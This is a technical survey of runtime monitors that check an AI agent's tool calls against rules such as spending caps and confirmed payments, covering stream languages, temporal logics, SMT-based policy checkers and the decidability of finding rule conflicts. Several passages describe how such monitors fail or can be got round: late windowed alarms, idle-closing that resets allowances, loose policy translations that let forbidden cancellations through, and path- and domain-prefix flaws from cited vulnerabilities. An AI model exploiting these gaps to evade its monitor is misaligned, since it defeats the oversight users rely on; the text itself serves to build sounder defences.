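In LOLA, every stream has a value at every step, which suits a clocked circuit better than an agent. *Real-time Stream-based Monitoring* (Faymonville, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2017) extends it to RTLola, where inputs can arrive at any time and an output can, for example, sum the payments from the last 24 hours. RTLola divides time into panes and keeps one subtotal per pane, so a 24-hour window with one-minute panes needs 1,440 subtotals, however many payments there are. This works for sums, counts and averages. A median needs all the values, so it has no fixed memory bound if they arrive at an unknown rate.

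Panes can make a monitor too late to block a call. In the 2020 description of RTLola, a stream with a sliding window must run at a fixed rate, and a pane is the time between two evaluations. Suppose RTLola checks the 500-euro cap once a minute, and the agent pays 400 euros at 12:00:10 and again at 12:00:40. The alarm comes at 12:01, after both payments have gone out. The monitor could instead check each payment by adding all payments since the last evaluation to the last window total. This can be slightly too strict, because older payments may have left the window in the meantime. The calendar-day total avoids the problem because it needs no window and is updated at each payment. *FPGA Stream-Monitoring of Real-time Properties* (2020) justifies the fixed rate by arguing that it makes RTLola easier to translate into hardware, but this is of little use to an agent's payment software.

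TeSSLa, which Convent, Hungerecker and colleagues (2018), in *TeSSLa*, define with a handful of operators, updates its streams when events arrive. A running total is

`total := merge(last(total, pay) + pay, 0)`

At each payment, `last` fetches the previous total, and `merge` supplies the 0 at the start. Each `last` stores one value. Authors can build their own windows from such equations, but a window that keeps individual payments in a queue has no fixed memory bound. Timestamps within a TeSSLa stream must be unique, so the software must order simultaneous payments first.

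Striver goes back to LOLA's explicit offsets but applies them to events at arbitrary times. In *Stream runtime verification of real-time event-streams with the Striver Language*, Gorostiaga and Sánchez add windows that can end at any moment. They point out that the 2017 RTLola can't express "no more than $k$ events in any three seconds" because its outputs occur only at inputs or at regular ticks. For a spending cap, it is enough to compute the total over the last 24 hours at each payment, since the total rises only then.

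Stream languages that can produce an output without a new input are useful for deadlines. If the agent must send a message within an hour of a refund, TeSSLa's `delay` can create an event when the hour is up. MonPoly's clock moves only when an event arrives, so it may report the missing message much later. *Hybrid Hierarchical Runtime Verification for Edge-IoT Security* (Kekatos, Chintri and colleagues, 2026) runs MonPoly and RTLola side by side for this reason. In its attack scenario, the attacker sends one malicious request from a hijacked device and then goes silent, and RTLola raises the alarm after five seconds. MonPoly reads the merged events of all the devices, so it would stall only if every device went silent. With a single agent, MonPoly is more likely to stall, because a session often just ends. A timer could send MonPoly regular clock events, but as Kekatos and colleagues note,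 part of the rule would then be outside the specification.

### One stream per recipient

For a cap per recipient, RTLola has parameterized streams, which are templates with a separate copy, or instance, for each value. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025), in *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring*, explain the current syntax. If the software logs `newday` as an event at midnight, the cap is roughly

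```
output spent(r)
  spawn with recipient
  eval when r = recipient
       with spent(r).offset(by: -1).defaults(to: 0) + amount
  close when newday

trigger spent(recipient).hold(or: 0) > 500
```

The first payment to ACME creates the instance `spent(ACME)`, later payments to ACME update it, and it is deleted at midnight. `hold` fetches an instance's latest value. If the agent pays ACME 300, Bolt 400 and then ACME 250, the ACME instance reaches 550 and triggers the alarm, while Bolt's stays at 400.

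The condition `r = recipient` lets the monitor look up the one instance it has to update, so the time per payment doesn't depend on the number of recipients, but the memory does. The memory bound computed in advance is now the memory per instance times the largest possible number of instances, so the rule's author has to know how many recipients the agent can pay in a day.

*Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and Kohn, 2026) defines a semantics in which closing an instance erases its history, so an instance that opens again starts from nothing. It is therefore safe to close an instance once a fresh one would behave identically. This happens at midnight for the calendar cap, when the total returns to 0, and 24 hours after the recipient's last payment for a 24-hour cap. A rule author who closes instances after an idle hour to save memory gives the agent a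 new allowance after each idle hour.

Faymonville and colleagues measured the time and memory that instances needed on 100,000 Amazon video reviews, with several streams per product. They closed a product's instances when its reviews became too rare. Event-driven evaluation, which updates at each review and has no memory guarantee, took 3.2 seconds in total and 89 MB. Evaluating at a fixed rate of about once every 17 minutes of log time took 190 seconds and 727 MB.

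Instances also add a new kind of error, in which one stream reads another that has no value at that moment. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and Kohn detect this with a type checker, which took under 6 milliseconds on five short aerospace specifications and 0.6 seconds on an 86-line one. The checker compares conditions by their form, so it can't use the fact that $i > 7$ implies $i > 5$, and it rejects some specifications that would run correctly.

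### The payment rule as a stream program

For the payment rule, MonPoly needs only the line `pay(x,y) AND NOT ONCE confirm(x,y)`. In a stream language, the author also has to say where the confirmed pairs are stored. One option is a stream whose value is a set. *Declarative Stream Runtime Verification (hLola)* (2020) writes "once" as a LOLA stream of true-or-false values, and the same equation works with a set of pairs:

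```
confirmed = confirmed[-1,{}] union new_confirmations
trigger is_pay and not ((recipient, amount) in confirmed)
```

This is the table that MonPoly stores, written by hand. The largest offset is still 1, but the single stored value grows with every new pair, so the memory analysis no longer gives a useful bound.

The other option is one instance per pair:

```
output confirmed(r, a)
  spawn when kind = "confirm" with (recipient, amount)
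  eval when r = recipient && a = amount with true

trigger kind = "pay" && !confirmed(recipient, amount).hold(or: false)
```

At event 3 of the running trace, the monitor finds no instance for (ACME, 80), so `hold` returns its default, false, and the alarm goes off. This default implements "not once". To make confirmations single-use, we add a line that closes the instance when the agent makes that payment. Event 4 then closes (ACME, 120), and event 5 raises an alarm. The extra line also frees memory, since a closed pair is in the same state as one that nobody ever confirmed.

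If two identical confirmations should allow two identical payments, the stream program is the simpler one. Each pair gets a counter that goes up at a confirmation and down at a payment, with an alarm below 0. In the running trace, event 3 takes (ACME, 80) to −1 and event 5 takes (ACME, 120) to −1, so the monitor catches both. The MFOTL version with two counts needed a second part to catch event 3. D’Angelo and colleagues use such a counter to check that there are never fewer *a*'s than *b*'s. (Their trigger is `s <= 0`, which also fires when the numbers are equal. It should be `s < 0`.)

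Rules that contain quantifiers are laborious to write as streams. For example, a rule may require that every manager now in office has approved the payment. RTLola can test whether all instances of a stream are true, but the rule's author must first define a stream that records approvals for each manager, recipient and amount, and a second stream, with an instance for each manager in office, that looks up the approval of the current payment. In MFOTL, the author can write this with the quantifier "for every $m$".

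### The case for each side

D'Angelo and colleagues argue that yes-or-no rules are often too easy for a finite trace to satisfy. For example, every finite trace satisfies "each packet is retransmitted only finitely many times", but the average number of retransmissions is useful to know. For an agent, the average number of retries per failed call can similarly be computed by dividing one counter by another. Faymonville and colleagues add that most monitors built from temporal logic give only Boolean verdicts. MonPoly is a partial exception, since it lists the values that break a rule and, with aggregation, their totals.

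Kekatos and colleagues chose MonPoly for their replay of agent attacks because they consider RTLola and TeSSLa strong on numbers but weaker at joining events on arbitrary recipient names. In *From Complex Event Processing to Simple Event Processing*, Hallé (2017) explains that a query engine can join a stream with itself only if there is a limit on how far apart the two events can be. The payment rule has no such limit, because the user may confirm a payment long before the agent makes it. For a similar rule about auctions, Hallé recommends storing the last price of each item, and the set of confirmed pairs serves the same purpose for payments.

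In *Hierarchical Security Monitoring for Edge-IoT*, Kekatos, Chintri and colleagues (2026) go further and write that RTLola and TeSSLa cannot correlate events across devices, for example to raise an alarm when three different devices each behave suspiciously within 60 seconds. This is too strong for RTLola, which can keep one instance per device and count how many were recently suspicious if it receives the merged events of all devices. In the study with the silent attacker, the group says only that such languages express these joins "less naturally", which fits the payment rule too.

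Timings don't settle the choice between MonPoly and the stream languages descended from LOLA. In the three-device study, TeSSLa took less than a microsecond per event and MonPoly took microseconds per verdict, but TeSSLa checked single devices while MonPoly compared devices with one another. The comparison of MonPoly with STREAM used the same rules for both, but STREAM is a query engine, not a descendant of LOLA.

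The exact results on translation don't cover quantified data. Gorostiaga and Sánchez translate TeSSLa into Striver under some assumptions. They also translate signal temporal logic, which describes numerical signals over time, into Striver. Convent and colleagues prove that TeSSLa with only true-or-false values, and no arithmetic on time, is exactly as expressive as deterministic finite-state machines with output. By the pigeonhole argument, that fragment can't check the payment rule for unlimited pairs. With unbounded data types, TeSSLa can compute essentially any output that depends only on the events so far. But the proof stores everything it needs to remember in one value and updates it with an arbitrary function, so the rule is written in ordinary code.

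## Arithmetic and string relations between arguments

The payment rule only asks whether two arguments are equal. Other rules relate arguments by arithmetic or by what their strings contain:

- The agent may pay at most 2 percent more than the user confirmed.
- A recipient's e-mail address must belong to the company's domain.
- The agent may write a file only inside a folder that the user approved.
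- A refund must equal the price minus the cancellation fee.

To state such rules, we add interpreted functions and relations to the logic. These are symbols with a fixed meaning, such as +, ≤ or "begins with". The rules about the 2 percent tolerance and the approved folder become

$$\text{pay}(x,a) \rightarrow \text{for some } b:\ \text{once confirm}(x,b) \text{ and } 100a \le 102b$$

$$\text{write}(f) \rightarrow \text{for some } d:\ \text{once approve}(d) \text{ and under}(f,d)$$

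Here under($f$, $d$) is true if the path $f$ lies inside the folder $d$. Amounts are in whole cents, and writing $100a \le 102b$ instead of $a \le 1.02b$ avoids fractions, so a rounding error can't change the result for a borderline payment.

Event 3 of the running trace pays ACME 80 after a confirmation of 120. It passes the tolerance rule because the rule has no lower limit. If the user wants a tolerance in both directions, we add $98b \le 100a$, which makes event 3 a breach again.

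A tolerance also interferes with single-use confirmations. The earlier rule checked that the agent hadn't made the same payment, with the same amount, since the confirmation. If we merely loosened the amount, one confirmation of 120 would cover payments of 120, 121 and 122, because each amount is new. With numbered confirmations, the rule has to exclude every earlier payment that cites number $c$, whatever its amount $z$:

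$$\text{pay}(c,x,a) \rightarrow \text{for some } b:\ \text{previous}\big((\text{not for some } z,\ \text{pay}(c,x,z)) \text{ since confirm}(c,x,b)\big) \text{ and } 100a \le 102b$$

### Evaluating a function once its inputs are known

For the refund rule, suppose the log has the events price($o$, $p$), fee($o$, $q$) and refund($o$, $r$) for an order $o$. At a refund, the monitor looks up the price and the fee and tests whether $r = p - q$. The test can use any computable function, such as a currency conversion or a regular-expression match, because the monitor only has to run it on values it already has. Sapien lets authors write such tests in Python.

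This fails if the monitor reaches a comparison before it has the values. Suppose we want to find payments that are smaller than some amount the user confirmed for the same recipient:

`EXISTS y. (pay(r,x) AND x < y) AND (ONCE confirm(r,y))`

Working from the inside out, the monitor would first need a table of all `y` larger than the payment, which is infinite. Moving the brackets solves the problem without changing the meaning:

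`EXISTS y. (pay(r,x) AND (ONCE confirm(r,y))) AND x < y`

Now the confirmations supply a finite list of candidates for `y`, and the comparison only removes rows. In `EXISTS y. pay(r,x) AND x < y`, nothing supplies candidates for `y`, so reordering the conditions can't help. The formula is also useless as a rule because there is always a number larger than `x`. Its author probably forgot to specify where `y` comes from.

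Under the safe-range test, "$x < y$" restricts neither variable, while "$r = p - q$" restricts $r$ if other parts of the formula restrict $p$ and $q$. A function only supplies its output from its inputs, so to get the fee $q$ from the price $p$ and the refund $r$, the author has to rewrite the equation as $q = p - r$. If the function is a cryptographic hash, there is no practical way to recover an input from the output.

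Negation causes the same difficulty in the violation form of the tolerance rule:

`pay(x,a) AND NOT (EXISTS b. (ONCE confirm(x,b)) AND 100*a <= 102*b)`

The payment supplies `a` outside the negation, but the part inside has to produce its own table, and nothing there supplies `a`. The repair is to repeat the payment inside:

`pay(x,a) AND NOT (EXISTS b. pay(x,a) AND (ONCE confirm(x,b)) AND 100*a <= 102*b)`

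Comparisons can be as slow as near matching, but some rules can be checked faster. If the tolerance rule has only an upper limit and confirmations never expire, storing the largest confirmed amount per recipient is enough. For the folder rule, a function can list the folders that contain the file. The file /home/ana/work/a.txt lies in /home/ana/work, /home/ana, /home and /, so four exact lookups replace a comparison with every approved folder.

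### Paths and look-alike domains

Tests on known strings take little compute. For example, a finite automaton can check a string against a regular expression by reading each character once. Some common regular-expression libraries instead use backtracking, which can take exponential time on some strings, and an attacker may be able to supply such strings as the agent's arguments. Mistakes in the test itself are a more likely problem than speed.

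Suppose the user approves /home/ana/work, and the monitor checks whether a file's path begins with that string. Then /home/ana/work-private/keys passes, although it is in a different folder. The monitor should instead check that the path either equals the folder's path or begins with it followed by a slash. The reference file server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, had a similar flaw. According to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-53110 Detail* (2025), the server could give access to unintended files when a path shared a prefix with an allowed folder.

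Adding the slash doesn't help with symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. A link inside an approved folder can lead anywhere, and OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) records that the same server followed such links to unintended files. The path looks correct, so no test on the string alone can detect this. The recording software has to resolve the link through the file system and log the resulting path.

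Domain names need to be tested at the end rather than the start, because the owner of example.com controls every name that ends in .example.com. The coding agent Claude Code checked whether an address began with a trusted domain before fetching the page. NVD's *CVE-2026-24052 Detail* explains that an attacker could therefore have registered a domain such as modelcontextprotocol.io.example.com and received requests without the user's consent. Version 1.0.111 fixed the flaw. Checking that a name ends in acme.com isn't enough, since notacme.com does too. For an e-mail rule, the part after the @ must equal acme.com or, if subdomains count, end in .acme.com, including the dot.

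### When the values are still unknown

A monitor must sometimes determine whether suitable values exist. Suppose an agent has 500 euros for a train ticket and a hotel, and is about to pay 450 for the ticket. The payment is within the budget, but if every hotel costs at least 80 euros, the agent won't be able to afford both. A monitor can detect this only by reasoning about future payments.

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) is the problem of deciding whether any values make a formula true, where the formula may contain numbers, strings or other data with fixed rules. For example, no values of $t$ and $h$ satisfy $t = 450$, $h \ge 80$ and $t + h \le 500$ together. SMT solvers, such as Z3 and cvc5, are programs that check such formulas. The problem is decidable for linear arithmetic, which allows addition and multiplication by constants, meaning that an algorithm can always find the correct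 answer in finite time.

Geatti, Gianola and Gigante (2022), in *Linear Temporal Logic Modulo Theories over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, combine these formulas with time. They replace the propositions of LTL with formulas about data, which can compare values from different steps. Whether any trace satisfies such a formula is then undecidable in general, but it is semi-decidable if the data theory is decidable. Their procedure, which they built into the tool BLACK, finds a satisfying trace if there is one and may run forever if there is none. For propositional LTL on finite traces the search always ends, and *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) gives its complexity as PSPACE-complete. (Quantifiers over data can also make the problem undecidable without any arithmetic, which matters for finding conflicts between rules.)

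Semi-decidability means that the search may not end when no continuation of the trace can satisfy the rule, which is when a monitor should raise an alarm. In *Decidable Fragments of LTLf Modulo Theories (Extended Version)*, Geatti, Gianola and colleagues (2023) added a pruning rule to the search and proved that the search then always ends for formulas with a property they call finite memory.

### Looking ahead with arithmetic

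Felli, Montali and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces*, study monitors that take all possible continuations into account. Their formulas can also contain lookahead, written with a prime: if $x$ is a value now, $x'$ is its value at the next step. One of their examples requires that $x$ never decreases and at some point equals 2:

$$\text{always } (x' \ge x) \text{ and eventually } (x = 2)$$

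On the trace 0, 1, 3, 4, the verdicts are:

| Value of $x$ | Has $x$ been 2? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | violated so far, but still repairable |
| 1 | no | violated so far, but still repairable |
| 3 | no | permanently violated |
| 4 | no | permanently violated |

A finite automaton for the formula is in the same state after each of these steps, because it has recorded only that $x$ hasn't been 2 and hasn't decreased. The monitor also needs a condition on the current value, here $x \le 2$.

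To find this condition, Felli and colleagues call the current value $x_0$ and compute the possible continuations from it. A one-step continuation that reaches 2 gives "for some $u$: $u = x_0$, $x_0 \ne 2$, $x \ge u$ and $x = 2$". In linear arithmetic, the monitor can eliminate the quantifier, which leaves "$x_0 < 2$ and $x = 2$". The monitor repeats this for longer continuations until no new conditions appear. For some formulas, the calculation never ends because new conditions keep appearing.

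No better method can avoid this for all formulas. The proof uses two-counter machines, which are programs with two counters that they can increase by 1, decrease by 1 or compare with 0. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program of this kind ever reaches a given line. Let $x$ and $y$ be the counters and $s$ the current line. The instruction "at line 3, add 1 to $x$ and go to line 4" becomes

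$$s = 3 \text{ and } s' = 4 \text{ and } x' = x + 1 \text{ and } y' = y$$

A formula can require that the trace starts at the program's first line with both counters at 0, that every step follows one of the instructions, and that $s$ eventually equals the given line. Some trace satisfies this formula if and only if the program reaches that line. A monitor that could always detect when no continuation of a trace can satisfy the formula would therefore solve the undecidable problem of whether the program reaches that line.

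Felli and colleagues prove that the monitor can always compute its verdict under any one of these restrictions:

| Restriction | What a formula may contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No lookahead | any linear arithmetic within one step | amount + fee ≤ 500 |
| Monotonicity constraints | =, ≠, < and ≤ between variables and constants, also across steps | price′ < price |
| Integer periodicity constraints | equal variables, comparisons with constants, and remainders | $x$ and $y + 1$ have the same remainder modulo 7 |
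| Bounded lookback | any linear arithmetic, if chains of comparisons across steps have a limited length | 100 · payment′ ≤ 102 · quote |

The example in the last row compares each payment with the quote one step before, and the chain of dependencies ends there. A running total, with total′ = total + amount, meets none of the restrictions, because it uses addition and each total depends on the previous one. A monitor can still report when the total exceeds 500, but it is not guaranteed in general to be able to predict whether a more complicated condition on the total can still become true.

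Monitoring can be undecidable even when satisfiability is decidable. This is the case for gap-order constraints, which require one integer to exceed another by at least a fixed amount. The monitor must also determine whether a continuation can violate the formula, and the negated constraints can simulate counters.

*Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)* extends the approach to data in a read-only database. In its example, an agent looks through concert offers and always bookmarks the cheapest ticket so far. The user expects it to end up with ticket t123, which costs 100 euros. Once the agent bookmarks a ticket for less than 100 euros, it can no longer end up with t123, so the monitor immediately reports a permanent violation. A monitor that considers only the trace so far would wait until the end. The method always terminates for this example because the rules only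 compare prices and the links between database tables don't form cycles. The method excludes quantifiers, so it doesn't replace MFOTL for rules such as "every manager has approved".

Rules that only block calls rarely need any of this, because the values they compare are already known. Looking ahead is useful for warning the user early that a task can no longer succeed.

### Solving for unknown strings

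An author can use a solver to test a string condition before using it. For Claude Code's domain check, the author could ask whether any name begins with modelcontextprotocol.io but is neither that domain nor one of its subdomains. Only one string is unknown, and regular expressions describe both conditions, so a program can combine two finite automata and search for a string that both accept. One such string is the attacker's domain from the vulnerability report.

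The problem gets much harder when an equation joins several unknown strings, as in $x \cdot \text{"/"} \cdot y = y \cdot \text{"/"} \cdot x$, where the dot means concatenation. Gennadiĭ Makanin proved in 1977 that an algorithm can decide whether such an equation has a solution. *Quadratic word equations with regular constraints and the exponent of periodicity* (2025) describes how later work extended this result to strings that must also match regular expressions. Quine showed in 1946 that the problem is undecidable with unrestricted quantifiers, as *The Satisfiability of Extended Word Equations* (2018) notes.

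If the conditions may also compare lengths, for example by requiring $x$ to be twice as long as $y$, nobody knows whether the problem is decidable. *The Diophantine Problem with constraints in some free-by-cyclic groups* (2026) calls this a major open question and notes its importance for string solvers in security analysis. Rule authors who use such conditions have to be prepared for the solver to run out of time.

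### Tool-use policies as solver constraints

In *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, Winston, Winston and Just (2026) use Z3 to check an agent's tool calls against a written policy. They translate the policy into constraints with a language model's help. Before each call, another model extracts the relevant values from the conversation and the call's arguments. Z3 then looks for values of the remaining variables that satisfy the policy and permit the call. If none exist, the system blocks the call, tells the agent which constraints conflict, and lets it try again up to three times. Agent-C, a rule language for agents, also uses a solver.

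They tested the system on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. The agent had 13 tools and a 1,242-word policy, and it attempted each task four times. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) explains that some of the benchmark's tools carry out any well-formed call, even one the policy forbids, so the agent gets no error message when it breaks a rule with them.

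Adding the solver reduced the share of the agent's write calls (calls that change data) that were invalid from about half to 29%, but the agent also made fewer correct write calls. The overall success rate improved slightly, and the agent became more consistent. Its chance of succeeding in every attempt fell by 26% as the number of attempts rose from one to four, compared with 40% without the solver.

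Translating the policy was difficult. Winston and colleagues tried four methods:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| A language model writes the constraints directly | syntax errors, undefined symbols and incomplete rules |
| The model repairs its output using Z3's error messages | 50 to 60 lines of valid code, with many rules missing |
| Amazon's automated reasoning tool | about 600 lines and, according to a language model, 95% coverage, but many rules too loose |
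| The same tool with special instructions and manual corrections | the version used in the tests |

The cancellation rule is an example of a translation that was too loose. The policy allows a customer to cancel within 24 hours of booking, and the tool translated this as "if the booking is less than 24 hours old, cancellation is allowed". No constraint forbade a later cancellation, so Z3 could set "allowed" to true for a booking from three days ago, and the call went through. The translation has to include the converse, that cancellation is allowed *only if* one of the listed conditions holds.

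Such gaps would be less dangerous if the system asked the solver whether the policy is compatible with "allowed" being *false*, and permitted the call only if it isn't. The system would then block the call for the three-day-old booking, where "allowed" can be false, and permit it for a booking from an hour ago, where the rule forces "allowed" to be true. A missing rule, or a value that the language model fails to extract, would cause a wrongly blocked call instead of a violation. The original method lets Z3 choose unextracted values freely.

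The manual correction included running the benchmark and repairing rules that proved too loose. Winston and colleagues then measured the results on the same benchmark, so the 29% may be too optimistic for a policy not tuned this way. The check also depends on the second language model extracting the right values from the conversation. A monitor that takes a booking's date from a logged tool result avoids extraction errors for that date, and once it has all the values it can evaluate the rule without a solver.

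*interwhen* (2026) replaces the solver with ordinary checking programs. A language model writes one for each rule in the policy, such as a function that checks where a refund goes before the agent cancels an order. The model also writes a formal specification and a proof in the proof assistant Lean that the program meets it, which rules out programming errors relative to the specification. But the model derives the specification from the written policy, and if it leaves the "only if" out of the specification, the proof will still succeed.

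## Checking a set of rules for conflicts before any agent runs

Rules that are sensible one at a time can be impossible to follow together. Suppose two teams write rules for the same payment agent, and every payment has a number $n$. Customer service wants the person who requested a payment to approve it as well, as protection against forged requests. Finance wants nobody to approve their own request:

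$$A:\quad \text{pay}(n) \rightarrow \text{for some } p:\ \text{once}\big(\text{approve}(p,n) \text{ and once request}(p,n)\big)$$

$$B:\quad \text{approve}(q,n) \text{ and once request}(p,n) \rightarrow p \neq q$$

If Ana requests payment 7 and approves it herself, she breaks rule B. If Ben approves it instead, rule A blocks the payment. So the agent can never pay anyone, although each rule alone allows payments.

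The conflict disappears if we drop the arguments. A then only requires an approval after a request, B loses its comparison and requires nothing, and the trace "request, approve, pay" obeys both. Dropping arguments can also create a false conflict. Finance could have written B as "approve($p$, $n$) → not once request($p$, $n$)", which means the same. Without its arguments, this version forbids any approval after a request, even Ben's approval of Ana's request.

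### Four questions and one problem

An author may want to know several things about a set of rules $R$ in advance. Each of them reduces to satisfiability, the question whether any trace at all makes a formula true:

| Question | Formula to test | The answer is yes if the formula is |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent obey all the rules together? | $R$ | satisfiable |
| Does another rule $S$ follow from $R$? | $R$ and not $S$ | unsatisfiable |
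| Can a rule "if $T$, then $C$" ever fire? | $R$ and eventually $T$ | satisfiable |
| Is the trace so far already doomed? | $R$ and a description of the trace so far | unsatisfiable |

Testing whether all the rules can be obeyed together can miss a conflict. An agent that does nothing obeys both A and B, so the pair is satisfiable. To find the conflict, the rule writer also has to test whether A can fire, by adding "eventually, for some $n$, pay($n$)" to the rules.

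The rules' author also has to decide whether traces can be infinite. Suppose every e-mail must eventually be followed by one to the auditor. The e-mail to the auditor then needs another after it. A finite trace that contains any e-mail breaks this rule because no e-mail follows the last one, but an infinite trace can satisfy it. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (Artale, Mazzullo and Ozaki, 2022) identifies conditions under which the two kinds of trace give the same answers. Agent sessions end, so finite traces are usually the right choice.

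### Why checking a recorded trace is easier

Bauer and colleagues show that checking a recorded trace, whose length and values are known, against a formula of their first-order logic is PSPACE-complete, so it needs at most polynomial memory. Checking satisfiability means determining whether any possible trace, of any length and with any values, satisfies the formula. This is also PSPACE-complete for propositional LTL, but it is undecidable for their first-order logic.

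The proof hardly uses time, because a single position of a trace can hold finite tables of any size. By Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no algorithm can decide whether some finite tables make a given first-order formula true. An agent that logs one event at a time has at most one row per position, so this proof doesn't apply to it directly. Later in this section, ordinary accounting rules lead to the same result with one event per position.

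Satisfiability is at least semi-decidable if traces and tables are finite and the rules only test equality. A program can generate all traces in order of size, treating traces that differ only in the choice of names as one, and check each against the rules until it finds one that satisfies them.

### Tiling an infinite grid

On infinite traces the situation is worse. Take a finite set of square tile types with a color on each edge. The recurrent tiling problem asks whether copies of these tiles can cover a grid that extends infinitely upward and to the right, so that touching edges match and a certain type $t_0$ occurs infinitely often in the leftmost column. Rybakov and Shkatov, in *Algorithmic properties of first-order modal logics of the natural number line*, turn this problem into a temporal formula. Each moment is a row of the grid, each value is a column, and $P_t(x)$ means that column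 $x$ has a tile of type $t$ in the current row. With the operator "next", which they manage without, the conditions are short:

- Always, every $x$ has exactly one tile type.
- For every $x$, there is some $y$ with right($x$, $y$), and if right($x$, $y$), then always right($x$, $y$).
- Always, if right($x$, $y$) and $P_t(x)$, then $y$ has a type whose left edge matches the right edge of $t$.
- Always, if $P_t(x)$, then next $x$ has a type whose lower edge matches the upper edge of $t$.
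- For some $x$, always eventually $P_{t_0}(x)$.

Some infinite trace satisfies all five if and only if the tiling exists. The recurrent tiling problem is $\Sigma^1_1$-complete, which makes it much harder than the halting problem. The set of valid formulas (those true on every infinite trace) is therefore $\Pi^1_1$-hard. It is not recursively enumerable, which means that no program can list all and only the valid formulas, even with unlimited time. Ordinary first-order logic is also undecidable, but a program can list its valid formulas. Since $S$ follows from $R$ exactly when "if $R$, then $S$" is valid, no tool can confirm every true entailment between first-order temporal rules on infinite traces.

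Rybakov and Shkatov show that two variables and two one-place predicates are enough for this result. They replace right($x$, $y$) with a formula that means roughly "at some later moment, $P$ is true of $x$ and $Q$ is true of $y$". Like "always right($x$, $y$)", this formula preserves a relation between two values over time.

### The monodic fragment

Ian Hodkinson, Frank Wolter and Michael Zakharyaschev excluded such formulas in 2000 when they introduced the monodic fragment, in which every part of a formula that begins with a temporal operator has at most one free variable. An example from Artale and colleagues states that every reviewer reaches a moment after which all submissions they review will eventually be evaluated. The formula uses the relation reviews($x$, $y$), but only within a single moment. Its temporal operators apply to formulas about one reviewer or one submission.

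This restriction helps because only facts about single values can pass from one moment to the next. Values with the same facts are then interchangeable, so the values fall into finitely many groups, and a finite list of propositions can record which groups have members. *A General Automata Model for First-Order Temporal Logics (Extended Version)* (2024) uses this idea to prove again a general theorem from 2003: without equality, monodic satisfiability is decidable whenever satisfiability is decidable for the non-temporal part of the language. *Monodic fragments of predicate temporal logic*, a collection of abstracts by Hodkinson and others, gives the complexity for several choices of that part:

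| Non-temporal part | Complexity of monodic satisfiability |
|---|---|
| one variable | EXPSPACE-complete |
| two variables | EXPSPACE-complete |
| one-place predicates only | EXPSPACE-complete |
| packed formulas | 2EXPTIME-complete |

EXPSPACE allows memory exponential in the length of the formula, and 2EXPTIME allows doubly exponential time. In a packed formula, each quantifier needs a guard, a condition that relates the new variable to the others in use, as in "for every $y$ with confirm($x$, $y$)". Artale and colleagues prove that the three EXPSPACE results also hold on finite traces. Setting a maximum trace length lowers the complexity to NEXPTIME.

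Equality destroys decidability, because it makes counting possible. Treat the number of values that satisfy $P$ as a counter. This formula adds 1 to it:

$$\text{for some } x:\ \text{not } P(x) \text{ and next } P(x) \text{ and for every } y \neq x:\ \big(P(y) \leftrightarrow \text{next } P(y)\big)$$

Every temporal operator here applies to a formula with one free variable, so the formula is monodic. A similar formula subtracts 1 from the counter, and "no $x$ satisfies $P$" tests whether the counter is 0. With a second predicate for a second counter, monodic formulas can describe the two-counter machines from the previous section. On infinite traces the valid formulas are again not recursively enumerable, even with only two variables and one-place predicates. Counting is impossible without equality, because we could give every value a twin with the same facts and no formula would change its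 truth value. The packed fragment remains decidable with equality because it does not permit "for every $y \neq x$" as a guard.

### Making the payment rule monodic

The payment rule contains "once confirm($x$, $y$)", which has two free variables, so it is not monodic. One remedy is to give each transaction a number and mention only the number in the rule:

$$\text{pay}(n) \rightarrow \text{previous}\big((\text{not pay}(n)) \text{ since confirm}(n)\big)$$

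This single-use rule has one variable, so a program can decide whether it conflicts with other rules of the same kind. But the logic no longer contains the recipient or the amount. We can't restore them with a lasting fact payee($n$, $x$), because the condition that it stays true, "if payee($n$, $x$), then always payee($n$, $x$)", has two free variables under "always", just like right($x$, $y$).

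Ordinary software has to keep the link between the number and the payment details. When the user confirms payment 7, the software stores "ACME, 120" under that number, and the payment tool reads the details from this record. If the model could supply the details again, it could cite number 7 and pay ACME 80, and the call would still satisfy the rule.

If the list of recipients is fixed, the author can instead write one copy of the rule for each recipient and keep the amount as a variable. "Once confirm(ACME, $y$)" has only one free variable, so it is monodic. For 50 suppliers, this takes 50 copies instead of five million. The same approach works for A and B if the staff list is fixed. For Ana, B becomes "approve(Ana, $n$) → not once request(Ana, $n$)", and A becomes a list of alternatives, one per employee. A decision procedure for one variable would then find the conflict.

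Such a procedure also considers traces that an agent can't produce, such as those with two payments at the same moment. Without equality, the rules can't exclude these traces, because a payment and an exact duplicate would satisfy the same formulas. Any conflict the procedure finds is real, since it has ruled out every trace, including those with one event at a time, but a trace it finds that satisfies the rules may depend on simultaneous payments.

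### One register, two registers, and looking back

Data words, the traces that Demri and Lazić study, have exactly one value at each position. For LTL with the freeze quantifier, which stores the current value in a register, satisfiability on finite data words depends on the operators and the number of registers:

| Operators | One register | Two registers |
|---|---|---|
| next, until | decidable, but not primitive recursive | undecidable |
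| next, eventually, once | undecidable | undecidable |

On infinite data words, all four cases are undecidable.

"Not primitive recursive" means that the worst-case running time grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. *Complexity Hierarchies Beyond Elementary* (Schmitz, 2013) lists the problem for the corresponding one-register automata as Ackermann-complete. The value of the Ackermann function at the arguments 4 and 2 has 19,729 digits. A small set of rules may be much easier to check than this worst case.

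The undecidability proof with "once" uses conditions that we can read as rules for an accounts department. Suppose invoices are in euros or dollars, and the agent closes the books for each currency from time to time:

1. No two confirmations have the same number.
2. No two payments have the same number.
3. Once the user has confirmed an invoice, the agent must pay it before it next closes the books for that currency.
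4. Every payment has an earlier confirmation with the same number and currency.

The number of confirmed but unpaid euro invoices then serves as a counter. Each confirmation adds 1, each payment subtracts 1, and rule 3 lets the agent close the euro books only when the counter is 0. Dollar invoices give a second counter. The program is a set of propositional rules that specify which steps may follow each step, so deciding whether the workflow can ever reach its last step is the halting problem for two-counter machines.

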